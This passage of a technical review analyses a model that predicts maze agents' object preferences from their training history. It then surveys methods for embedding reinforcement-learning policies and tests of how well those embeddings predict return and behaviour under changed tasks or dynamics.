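| Method | Parameters | Full fit | Cross-validation | Fitted on one stage, tested on two | Fitted without distractors, tested with them |
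|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 57 | 0.1513 | 0.1532 | 0.1851 | 0.1535 |
| Ignores the order of stages | 57 | 0.1534 | 0.1554 | 0.2018 | 0.1577 |
| Adds values for pairs of features | 67 | 0.1605 | 0.1637 | 0.2009 | 0.1653 |
| No effects between features | 12 | 0.1765 | 0.1786 | 0.2069 | 0.1762 |
| Uses only the last stage | 57 | 0.2041 | 0.2073 | 0.2644 | 0.1900 |
| Uniform prediction | 0 | 0.3679 | 0.3679 | 0.3776 | 0.3656 |

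Cross-validation raises the full model's error by only about 1%, so the parameters are not overfitted to particular agents. The model does less well when it goes from one-stage to two-stage agents, removing 51% of the error of a uniform prediction, compared with 58% in cross-validation. This may be partly because two-stage agents are harder to predict with any parameters. Brown and Young do not report the full fit's error on two-stage agents alone, which would help separate this explanation from poorer transfer of the parameters.

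Of the alternatives, using only the last stage does worst, as expected given that old values persist. Removing the effects between features also increases the error noticeably. A version that has values for pairs of features, such as an extra value for red crosses, but no effects between features in training does better than the 12-parameter model and worse than the full one. A model with both pair values and effects between features might do better still, but it would have many more parameters.

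Ignoring the order of the two stages changes the cross-validation error by only 0.0022, which is less than the standard error for either version. Both versions probably used the same groups of agents, so a paired comparison could give a clearer answer.

The order matters more when the parameters are fitted only to one-stage agents. The two versions are identical for these agents, so the difference between 0.1851 and 0.2018 comes from how they treat the second stage. When the fit includes two-stage agents, the parameters of the version that ignores order can change to make up for much of this difference.

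The choice of goals is another reason for the near-tie. Brown and Young found strong effects of order only when the two goals shared a feature. The projection formula explains this, because projecting onto two perpendicular hyperplanes gives the same result in either order, and the hyperplanes for goals without a common feature are often nearly perpendicular. Of the 96 two-stage agents without distractors, only 40 had goals that shared exactly one feature, while 48 had goals with no common feature and 8 trained on the same goal twice.

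### Sources of the remaining error

Two best-case fits help explain the remaining error of 0.1513. Fitting 24 object scores directly to each agent's test behaviour gives an error of 0.0921, and fitting ten feature values to each agent gives 0.1247.

| Source of error | Calculation | Error | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score per object cannot describe the choices | 0.0921 | 0.0921 | 60.9% |
| Colour and shape values do not simply add | 0.1247 − 0.0921 | 0.0326 | 21.5% |
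| Training history does not give the best feature values | 0.1513 − 0.1247 | 0.0266 | 17.6% |

More than half the error would therefore remain even with the best possible score for every object. Sampling noise accounts for only a small part of it, about 0.01 at most with 100 episodes per pair. A better way to calculate the ten numbers from training history could reduce the total error by at most 0.0266.

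Measured against the 24-score ceiling, the model recovers

$$\frac{0.3679 - 0.1513}{0.3679 - 0.0921} \approx 79\%$$

of the possible improvement over a uniform prediction. Against the ten-value ceiling, it recovers 89%. Both figures would be lower with a baseline that predicts the average frequency of each outcome, which Brown and Young do not report.

More of the model's error comes from predicting whether an agent reaches either object than from predicting which one it reaches. The KL divergence for the three outcomes is the sum of these two errors, with the second weighted by how often the agent reaches an object. The weighted second error is therefore at most the average divergence for the two objects alone, which is 0.0750. The total in the same calculation is 0.1536, so at least 51% of it comes from predicting whether the agent reaches an object at all.

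Getting stuck could cause errors of this kind. Suppose an agent gets stuck in 20% of mazes, whatever objects they contain. The choice rule cannot represent this, because it always predicts fewer failures when a maze contains two attractive objects instead of one.

The model correctly predicts the preferred object in 87.71% of pairs when "neither" is included as an outcome and in 79.03% when it is removed. Removing it cannot change which object the model ranks higher, so the two figures must cover different sets of pairs. The second set probably includes more pairs in which the agent rarely reached either object. The 89.73% for Elo scores also leaves out "neither" episodes, so it should be compared with 79.03%. On that comparison, the direct Elo scores are about 11 percentage points more accurate than predictions from training history.

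The model's object values also track the fitted Elo scores, with a rank correlation of 0.79 over 7,152 agent-object pairs. Subtracting each agent's average, which leaves only its relative preferences, raises the correlation to 0.81.

### New agents but familiar test mazes

The model's held-out tests cover new agents and new kinds of training, but no new pairs of objects. Only 66 of the 276 pairs contain two objects that each served as a goal for some agent.

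The model learned sensible similarities for the two untrained shapes from the test mazes. Of all the shapes, the circle is most similar to the diamond in $SS^{\mathsf T}$, and the hollow diamond is most similar to the ring. But the model did not predict these similarities before it was fitted to data that showed them. Green's status is less clear, because the paper's main text lists it as a distractor colour, while a figure caption says it appears only in evaluation.

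Brown and Young call the hollow diamond the weakest shape because its diagonal entry in $SS^{\mathsf T}$ is low. That entry would directly affect predictions only for an agent trained on a hollow diamond. The test choices constrain the entry only indirectly, so the ranking is not a measured result.

A test that holds out both agents and objects is still missing. A researcher could choose an object, such as the green ring, and remove its 23 pairs from every agent's data. They would also set aside a quarter of the agents, keeping all copies of the same first-stage network together. After fitting the parameters to the remaining data, they would predict how the held-out agents choose in the 23 missing pairs. The model can make this prediction because other objects provide information about green and about rings. The test would show whether the two values can be combined for an object left out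 of the fit.

Holding out an entire shape would be harder. Removing the four circles takes away 86 pairs and leaves no data on how circles relate to other shapes. The researcher would need another source, such as the overlap between the pictures of a circle and a diamond. If the similarities calculated from pictures matched those in $SS^{\mathsf T}$, the model might be able to predict choices involving new shapes without any data on how agents respond to them.

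### Other seeds, networks and settings

Brown and Young suggest that their many related training histories partly make up for the lack of repeated seeds. This helps with average effects, such as the influence of crosses, but the 0.0266 of error attributed to training history may still partly reflect random differences between networks.

The results also come from one training algorithm, one type of maze and a small convolutional network. Brown and Young suggest further work on other algorithms, such as deep Q-networks, and on longer sequences of training. They note that adding up feature values suits objects made from a colour and a shape, but may not suit more complicated goals.

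The preference for shape contrasts with an earlier result. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent on a yellow line, and it usually chose a yellow gem over a red line. Brown and Young attribute their result to the known bias of convolutional networks towards shape, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the earlier agent also used a convolutional network. Differences in the images may matter more. The earlier agent received shrunken images in which the line was often invisible, and its yellow goal appeared in two colour channels. Brown and Young's images showed every object at full size, and their red, green and blue objects used one channel each.

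The two results also conflict less than they seem to. In $SS^{\mathsf T}$, red and blue have larger diagonal entries than the diamond, so some colours outweigh some shapes even in the newer experiment. A line might be another weak shape, but Brown and Young did not test one.

There appear to be no published replies to the study or attempts to replicate it. Latent policy gradients assume that the first stage of training influences the effect of the second only through the ten latent numbers, so two agents with the same numbers should respond identically to further training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), a later study, examined versions of language models that matched in following instructions, refusing requests and general capability. It found that identical further training still changed them in different ways, depending on what they had learned late in their initial training.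 Language models are very different from small maze agents, but the assumption would be easy to test in mazes. A researcher could find agents with different histories and nearly equal scores for all 24 objects, retrain them on the same new goal and check whether their scores remain equal.

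## Testing learned policy embeddings on unseen dynamics and tasks

Latent policy gradients describe an agent by its values for colours and shapes, features the researchers chose in advance. For a robot arm or a walking machine, there is often no obvious list of features. Researchers can instead train a neural network to turn each policy into a vector, called a policy embedding. The numbers in this vector usually have no simple meaning, so researchers must test the embedding on new policies, tasks or dynamics to find out what it captures.

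### Predicting return from successor features

The pi2vec method of Scarpellini and colleagues predicts how well a robot-control policy will perform without running it. It uses recordings of other policies, or of people doing the task, along with the actions the evaluated policy would choose in the recorded states.

A pretrained image network turns each state $s$ into a list of features $\phi(s)$. For each policy $\pi$, the researchers train another network to estimate the successor features, which are the discounted sum of the features that the policy would encounter from $s$ onwards:

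$$\psi_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\phi(s_0) + \gamma\,\phi(s_1) + \gamma^2\phi(s_2) + \dots \mid s_0 = s\right].$$

This network learns from single recorded steps. Its estimate for one state should equal that state's features plus $\gamma$ times its estimate for the next state, where the policy under study chooses the next action. The embedding is the average over $n$ fixed reference states:

$$\Psi_\pi = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\psi_\pi(s_i).$$

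A linear regression, fitted to policies with known returns, then converts $\Psi_\pi$ into a predicted return.

Successor features are well suited to changes of task because, if the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the average return from the reference states is the same weighted sum of the numbers in $\Psi_\pi$. Suppose a mouse's two features record arrival at the cheese and at the corner, and its embedding is (0.7, 0.2). Its average return is 0.7 if only the cheese earns a point and 0.2 if only the corner does. Changed dynamics are harder to handle because they can change the embedding itself. On a slippery floor, for example, the mouse may end up in different places.

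Scarpellini and colleagues compared pi2vec with an older embedding that lists the policy's actions in the reference states. The table gives rank correlations between predicted and actual returns for held-out policies. The ranges come from different pretrained image features.

| Task | Number of policies | Listed actions | pi2vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a gear, real robot | 18 | −0.55 | −0.11 to 0.62 |
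| Inserting a gear, simulation | 18 | 0.65 | 0.22 to 0.68 |
| Stacking blocks, real robot | 12 | 0.79 | 0.03 to 0.78 |

With the best features, pi2vec did much better on one task and about equally well on the other two, but it was nearly useless for stacking when given the wrong features. The samples are small, since threefold cross-validation leaves only four to six policies in each test group.

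These tests used new policies on the same task. The simulated gear policies also included two checkpoints from each training run, and a random split could put one in the training set and the other in the test set. In a stricter test on an assembly task, the researchers held out all the checkpoints of one policy together. The rank correlation was 0.19 for pi2vec, with a margin of error of 0.36, and −0.19 for listed actions.

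In *Learning Policy Representations in Multiagent Systems*, Grover, Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2018) computed embeddings from recorded matches between 25 simulated wrestling robots. The embeddings predicted the outcomes of new matches with 73% accuracy when the agents were familiar to the embedding network, but only 56% when they were new to it.

Scarpellini and colleagues also tested a shift in what the policies observed. Policies trained on images from a right-hand camera were given images from a left-hand one. The average error of pi2vec's predicted returns was 23% of the range of returns, compared with 36% for listed actions. The policy pi2vec ranked highest fell short of the best one by 30% of the range, compared with 48% for listed actions. This is encouraging, but the test covers only one assembly task and one change of camera.

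### Choosing among stored policies

In *LEVER*, Vitenko, Ibrahim and Amer-Yahia (2026) used pi2vec embeddings to choose policies for new combinations of familiar tasks. Their agents moved through grids of 8 by 8 or 16 by 16 squares. Stored policies were trained to reach an exit, collect gold, avoid hazards or reach a lever, and each new task summed the rewards for several of these goals.

For each part of a new task, the system predicts the returns of suitable stored policies from their embeddings and keeps the one or few with the highest predictions. It combines the chosen policies by adding their action-value estimates. If it has kept several candidates, it also predicts the return of each combination and picks the best. To prevent leakage, Vitenko and colleagues fitted the predictor only to policies that would have been available at that stage.

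When only immediate rewards counted ($\gamma = 0$), the results came close to those of policies trained from scratch on the combined reward. They were worse when later rewards counted too. Adding value estimates no longer gives the correct values for a combined task then, so the worse results do not necessarily mean that the embeddings were worse.

The system also made ranking mistakes. Keeping three candidates for each part of a task gave higher returns than keeping one, but keeping more than three helped little. The researchers ran every stored policy on the combined tasks to find the best available return, and attribute the system's shortfall to errors in retrieving and ranking policies. These tests used new combined rewards but kept the same rules of movement.

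### Separate vectors for policy and dynamics

The same policy can get very different returns under different dynamics. *Fast Adaptation to New Environments via Policy-Dynamics Value Functions* (Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) reports a policy with a return of 598 in one environment and −299 in another. The paper's method therefore uses one vector for the policy and another for the dynamics.

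They studied a spaceship steering between electric charges, a swimmer in a current, and a four-legged "ant" that walked in wind or had legs of different lengths. For each task they trained 75 policies and recorded them in all the training environments, including ones in which the policy had not trained. The method then has three parts:

- A policy encoder turns the states and actions from one episode into eight numbers. A decoder learns to predict the policy's action from these numbers and the current state.
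- A dynamics encoder turns the first one to four steps of an episode into two or eight numbers. Its decoder learns to predict the next state from these numbers, the current state and the action.
- A value network predicts the return from the starting state $s_0$, the policy vector $z_\pi$ and the dynamics vector $z_d$, using the formula $\hat G = z_\pi^{\mathsf T} A(s_0, z_d)\, z_\pi$.

All policy vectors have length 1, so the method can compute the one with the highest predicted return directly from the matrix $A$. In a new environment, an existing policy acts for the first one to four steps, which is enough to compute the dynamics vector. The method then finds the best policy vector, and the decoder uses it to choose actions for the rest of the episode.

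Raileanu and colleagues tested on dynamics that were absent from training. For the spaceship, the swimmer and the ant in wind, they varied an angle, such as the direction of the current, in steps of 18 degrees. They trained on 15 consecutive angles and tested on the other five, so every test angle was within 54 degrees of a training angle. Varying the ant's leg lengths was a harder test, because the upper leg segments had the same length in all the training environments and different lengths in the test environments.

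The method got higher rewards than the alternatives in most test environments. For the spaceship and the swimmer, it sometimes did as well as a policy trained directly in the test environment. It also did better overall than reusing a policy from the training environment whose dynamics vector was most similar, which suggests that the policy vectors helped.

These results measure the return of the chosen policy, not the accuracy of the predictions for the other policies. The formula also predicts the same return for a policy vector and its negative, even though the decoder may turn them into different policies. The decoder could be inaccurate in states outside its training data. To reduce this problem, Raileanu and colleagues ran the method's chosen policies in the training environments and added the states they visited to the decoder's training data.

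### Compressing a policy's weights

In *From Parameters to Behaviors*, Tenedini and colleagues used an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input to a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it. The input is a policy's complete list of weights. The autoencoder does not have to reproduce these weights, only weights that lead to similar actions. For a policy $\pi$ and its rebuilt version $\hat\pi$, the training error is

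$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\lVert \pi(s_j) - \hat\pi(s_j)\rVert^2,$$

where the computer draws $M = 1{,}000$ states at each training step from a set of about 3,000.

The researchers randomly generated policy networks and kept the 10% with the most unusual actions. The compression did not use rewards, so every task was new to the autoencoder, but the dynamics stayed the same.

The main score, performance recovery, compares the best policy found by decoding many vectors with the best and worst policies in the original collection:

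$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{best decoded} - \text{worst original}}{\text{best original} - \text{worst original}}.$$

The table gives average recovery in Mountain Car, where a car in a valley has to build up speed to climb a hill. The collections contained 50,000 policies before the selection.

| Weights in each policy | Task | 1 number | 2 numbers | 3 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | Reach the hilltop | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
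| 17 | Drive fast | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| 1,185 | Reach the hilltop | 0.66 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| 1,185 | Drive fast | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| 121,801 | Reach the hilltop | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 121,801 | Drive fast | 0.68 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The greatest compression was from 121,801 weights to one number. However, compressing the smallest policies to one number often failed, because training became unstable and nearly all the vectors decoded to the same behaviour. Tenedini and colleagues conjecture that the number of dimensions needed depends on the environment rather than the size of the policy network. The results with one number support this only partly, since they vary greatly with network size.

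More complicated movements needed longer vectors. In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, recovery for front flips was 0.54 with vectors of five numbers and 1.20 with vectors of 16. Longer vectors could not make up for behaviour that was rare in the collection. In a Mountain Car task that rewarded staying high on the slopes, recovery was at most 0.57 for the collections in the table.

Recovery is a weaker test than fidelity, because a score of 1 shows that some vector decodes to a policy as good as the best original, but not that each policy's own vector decodes to a policy that acts like the original. A fidelity test would encode policies left out of training, decode the resulting vectors, and compare the decoded policies' actions with the originals' in states outside the 3,000.

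### What the reference states leave out

All these embeddings depend on a limited set of states, so two policies that act differently only in other states can receive the same vector. Suppose an embedding lists the probability that a mouse moves up in three reference states, all taken from training mazes with the cheese in the top-right corner. Mouse A looks for cheese, and mouse B heads for the corner.

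| Reference state | Mouse A | Mouse B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Start of a training maze | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2. Corridor in a training maze | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3. Fork in a training maze | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 4. Fork with the cheese below and the corner above | 0.1 | 0.9 |

If the embedding uses only the first three states, it is (0.9, 0.2, 0.7) for both mice. Any forecast based on it must be wrong by at least 0.4 for one of the mice at the fourth fork, by the lower bound for policies with equal summaries. Adding the fourth state gives the two mice different embeddings.

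The fourth state must not also serve as the test, so the researcher needs other mazes with the cheese moved. Even with these mazes, the researcher cannot determine whether behaviour in training alone would have been enough to distinguish the mice.

An embedding that lists actions cannot separate the mice without a fourth state of this kind. *Goal-Conditioned Generators of Deep Policies* (2022) describes the same limitation in a network that creates policies. The network ignores any change to the weights that does not alter the actions in the reference states.

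Pi2vec's successor features may reflect how policies differ in states that follow a reference state. But the method uses a policy's actions only in recorded states, so policies that agree in all of them get the same embedding, apart from random variation in training. Averaging over reference states can also hide differences. If mouse A goes to the cheese from one reference state and to the corner from another, and mouse B does the reverse, their averages may be equal.

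An autoencoder that takes the weights as input could give the two mice different vectors by accident, but its training error does not favor this. The policy encoder of Raileanu and colleagues uses the states in a recorded episode instead of fixed reference states, so it misses differences in how policies act in states they did not visit.

### Choosing reference states

The simplest choice is a random sample of recorded states. For the stacking task, Scarpellini and colleagues sampled one state from each of 5,000 recordings. If only 0.1% of recorded states separate two policies, a random sample needs about 3,000 states for a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If no recorded state separates them, as with the two mice, a larger sample doesn't help.

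Scarpellini and colleagues also tried using only the first state of each recording in an assembly task, filmed from three camera positions. The method tolerated this poor coverage with only one of four types of image feature. The rank correlation stayed between 0.58 and 0.59 with that type, but was between 0.02 and 0.36 with the other three.

States spread evenly over all possible positions and speeds can include situations that no recording contains. Even spacing works well in Mountain Car, where a state has only two numbers and 3,000 states make a grid of about 55 by 55. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, a state has 11 numbers. A grid with just two values for each would need $2^{11} = 2{,}048$ states, and many of them might be positions the robot could never reach.

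In *General Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, Faccio, Ramesh and colleagues (2022) learned the reference states together with the prediction network, adjusting both to reduce the error in predicted return. They used 200 states in their main experiments. Matching a near-optimal policy's actions in three learned states was enough to copy its behaviour in Swimmer, and five were enough in Hopper. However, the states most useful for predicting return in one environment may not reveal what a policy would do after a shift. If both mice always reach the cheese in training, learning a state that separates them does not help predict return.

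Researchers can also sample states from each policy's own behaviour, as *Learning Policy Representations for Steerable Behavior Synthesis* (2026) does. Those states are relevant to the policy's normal performance, but they would not include a maze with the cheese moved, because neither mouse would visit one during ordinary training.

For shifted levels, it is probably best to combine ordinary states with a few built to separate plausible goals. The researcher should report fidelity with and without these special states. They can have little influence if the method averages over many states. The two mice differ by 0.8 in the fourth state, so their average squared difference is $0.64/4 = 0.16$ over four states but only about 0.0002 over 3,000. An autoencoder trained on that average could fail to encode the difference with almost no increase in its loss.

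Adding reference states also lengthens an embedding that lists actions. *Towards Learning Representations of Policies in Two-Player Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares a complete list with shorter embeddings in two simplified poker games. Kuhn poker has 12 possible decision situations, so the complete list has 24 numbers. Leduc poker has 936 situations, and its complete list has 2,808 numbers. The table shows how much each embedding reduced the error in predicted payoffs, compared with always predicting the average.

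| Embedding | Kuhn, random opponent | Leduc, random opponent | Kuhn, any pair of policies | Leduc, any pair of policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete list of action probabilities | 72% | 22% | 78% | Ran out of memory |
| Recorded games, trained to recognize each policy | 71% | 28% | 47% | 9% |
| Recorded games, method of Grover and colleagues | 72% | 32% | 52% | 19% |
| Autoencoder that reproduces weights | 0% | 0% | −10% | −5% |
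| Autoencoder that reproduces actions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The complete list was best for pairs of policies in the small game. In Leduc it did worse than the embeddings from recorded games, although the difference was within the variation between three random seeds. A likely reason is overfitting, since a linear predictor with thousands of inputs needs many policies to fit well. The last row also shows a risk of compressing weights, because an autoencoder trained to reproduce actions gave embeddings that were useless for predicting payoffs here.

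Pi2vec averages over reference states, so adding more of them doesn't lengthen the embedding and only requires more evaluations of a trained network. The most compute-intensive part is training a separate successor-feature network for every policy, which took 50,000 to 100,000 steps each.

### A proxy task for success under shift

Researchers can sometimes predict how well a policy will perform under shift without embedding the policy. In *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) trained 240 image encoders and 11,520 policies for a robotic finger that had to touch or push a cube. Each encoder turned a camera picture into ten numbers, which the policy used to choose its actions.

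The researchers scored the encoders on a proxy task, a substitute for the real test. A small network learned to predict facts such as the cube's position from the ten numbers, and they measured its errors on pictures with cube colours missing from its training data. Learning to touch the cube took about 1,000 times as much computing.

Encoders with better scores tended to produce policies that earned more reward under similar shifts. Training reward was a less reliable predictor. It correlated with reward on colours that were new only to the policy, but not on colours that were also new to the encoder.

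Träuble and colleagues then tested 960 simulation-trained policies on a real robot with a red cube, and the proxy scores again correlated with success. Next they chose 50 policies whose encoders had high scores and tested them with green and blue cubes. About 80% placed the finger within 5 centimetres of the cube. They did not run low-scoring policies in this last test, so it does not show how much the selection helped.

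Each encoder gets one score, so policies trained with the same encoder but different seeds share it. The score can help researchers choose an encoder, but not explain why one of these policies succeeds and another fails.

### Predicting success and predicting behaviour

Most of these tests concern return or success, which are easier to predict than behaviour. If a mouse reaches the cheese in 50 of 100 mazes, a forecast of 50% is exactly right, but it doesn't identify which of the about $10^{29}$ possible sets of 50 mazes the mouse solved, or whether in the other 50 it went to the corner or got stuck.

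Ranking policies is even easier when their skill varies widely. In the real gear-insertion task, the standard deviation of the policies' returns was about 75% of the mean. An embedding that captured little more than general competence could rank such policies well, even without any information about their goals.

An embedding designed to predict return may benefit from discarding details of behaviour. Scarpellini and colleagues compared six policies that acted at random with six trained ones. With one type of image feature, the average distance between the random policies' pi2vec embeddings was only 3% of that between the trained ones. For listed actions, it was 39%. Treating the random policies as nearly identical makes sense for predicting return, since none achieves much, but it would be a drawback for predicting their next actions.

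A researcher could test two of the methods directly on behaviour, because their decoders turn a vector back into a policy. The researcher could compute a policy's vector from training states, run the original and decoded policies on levels with the cheese moved, and compare how often each reaches the cheese, the corner or neither.
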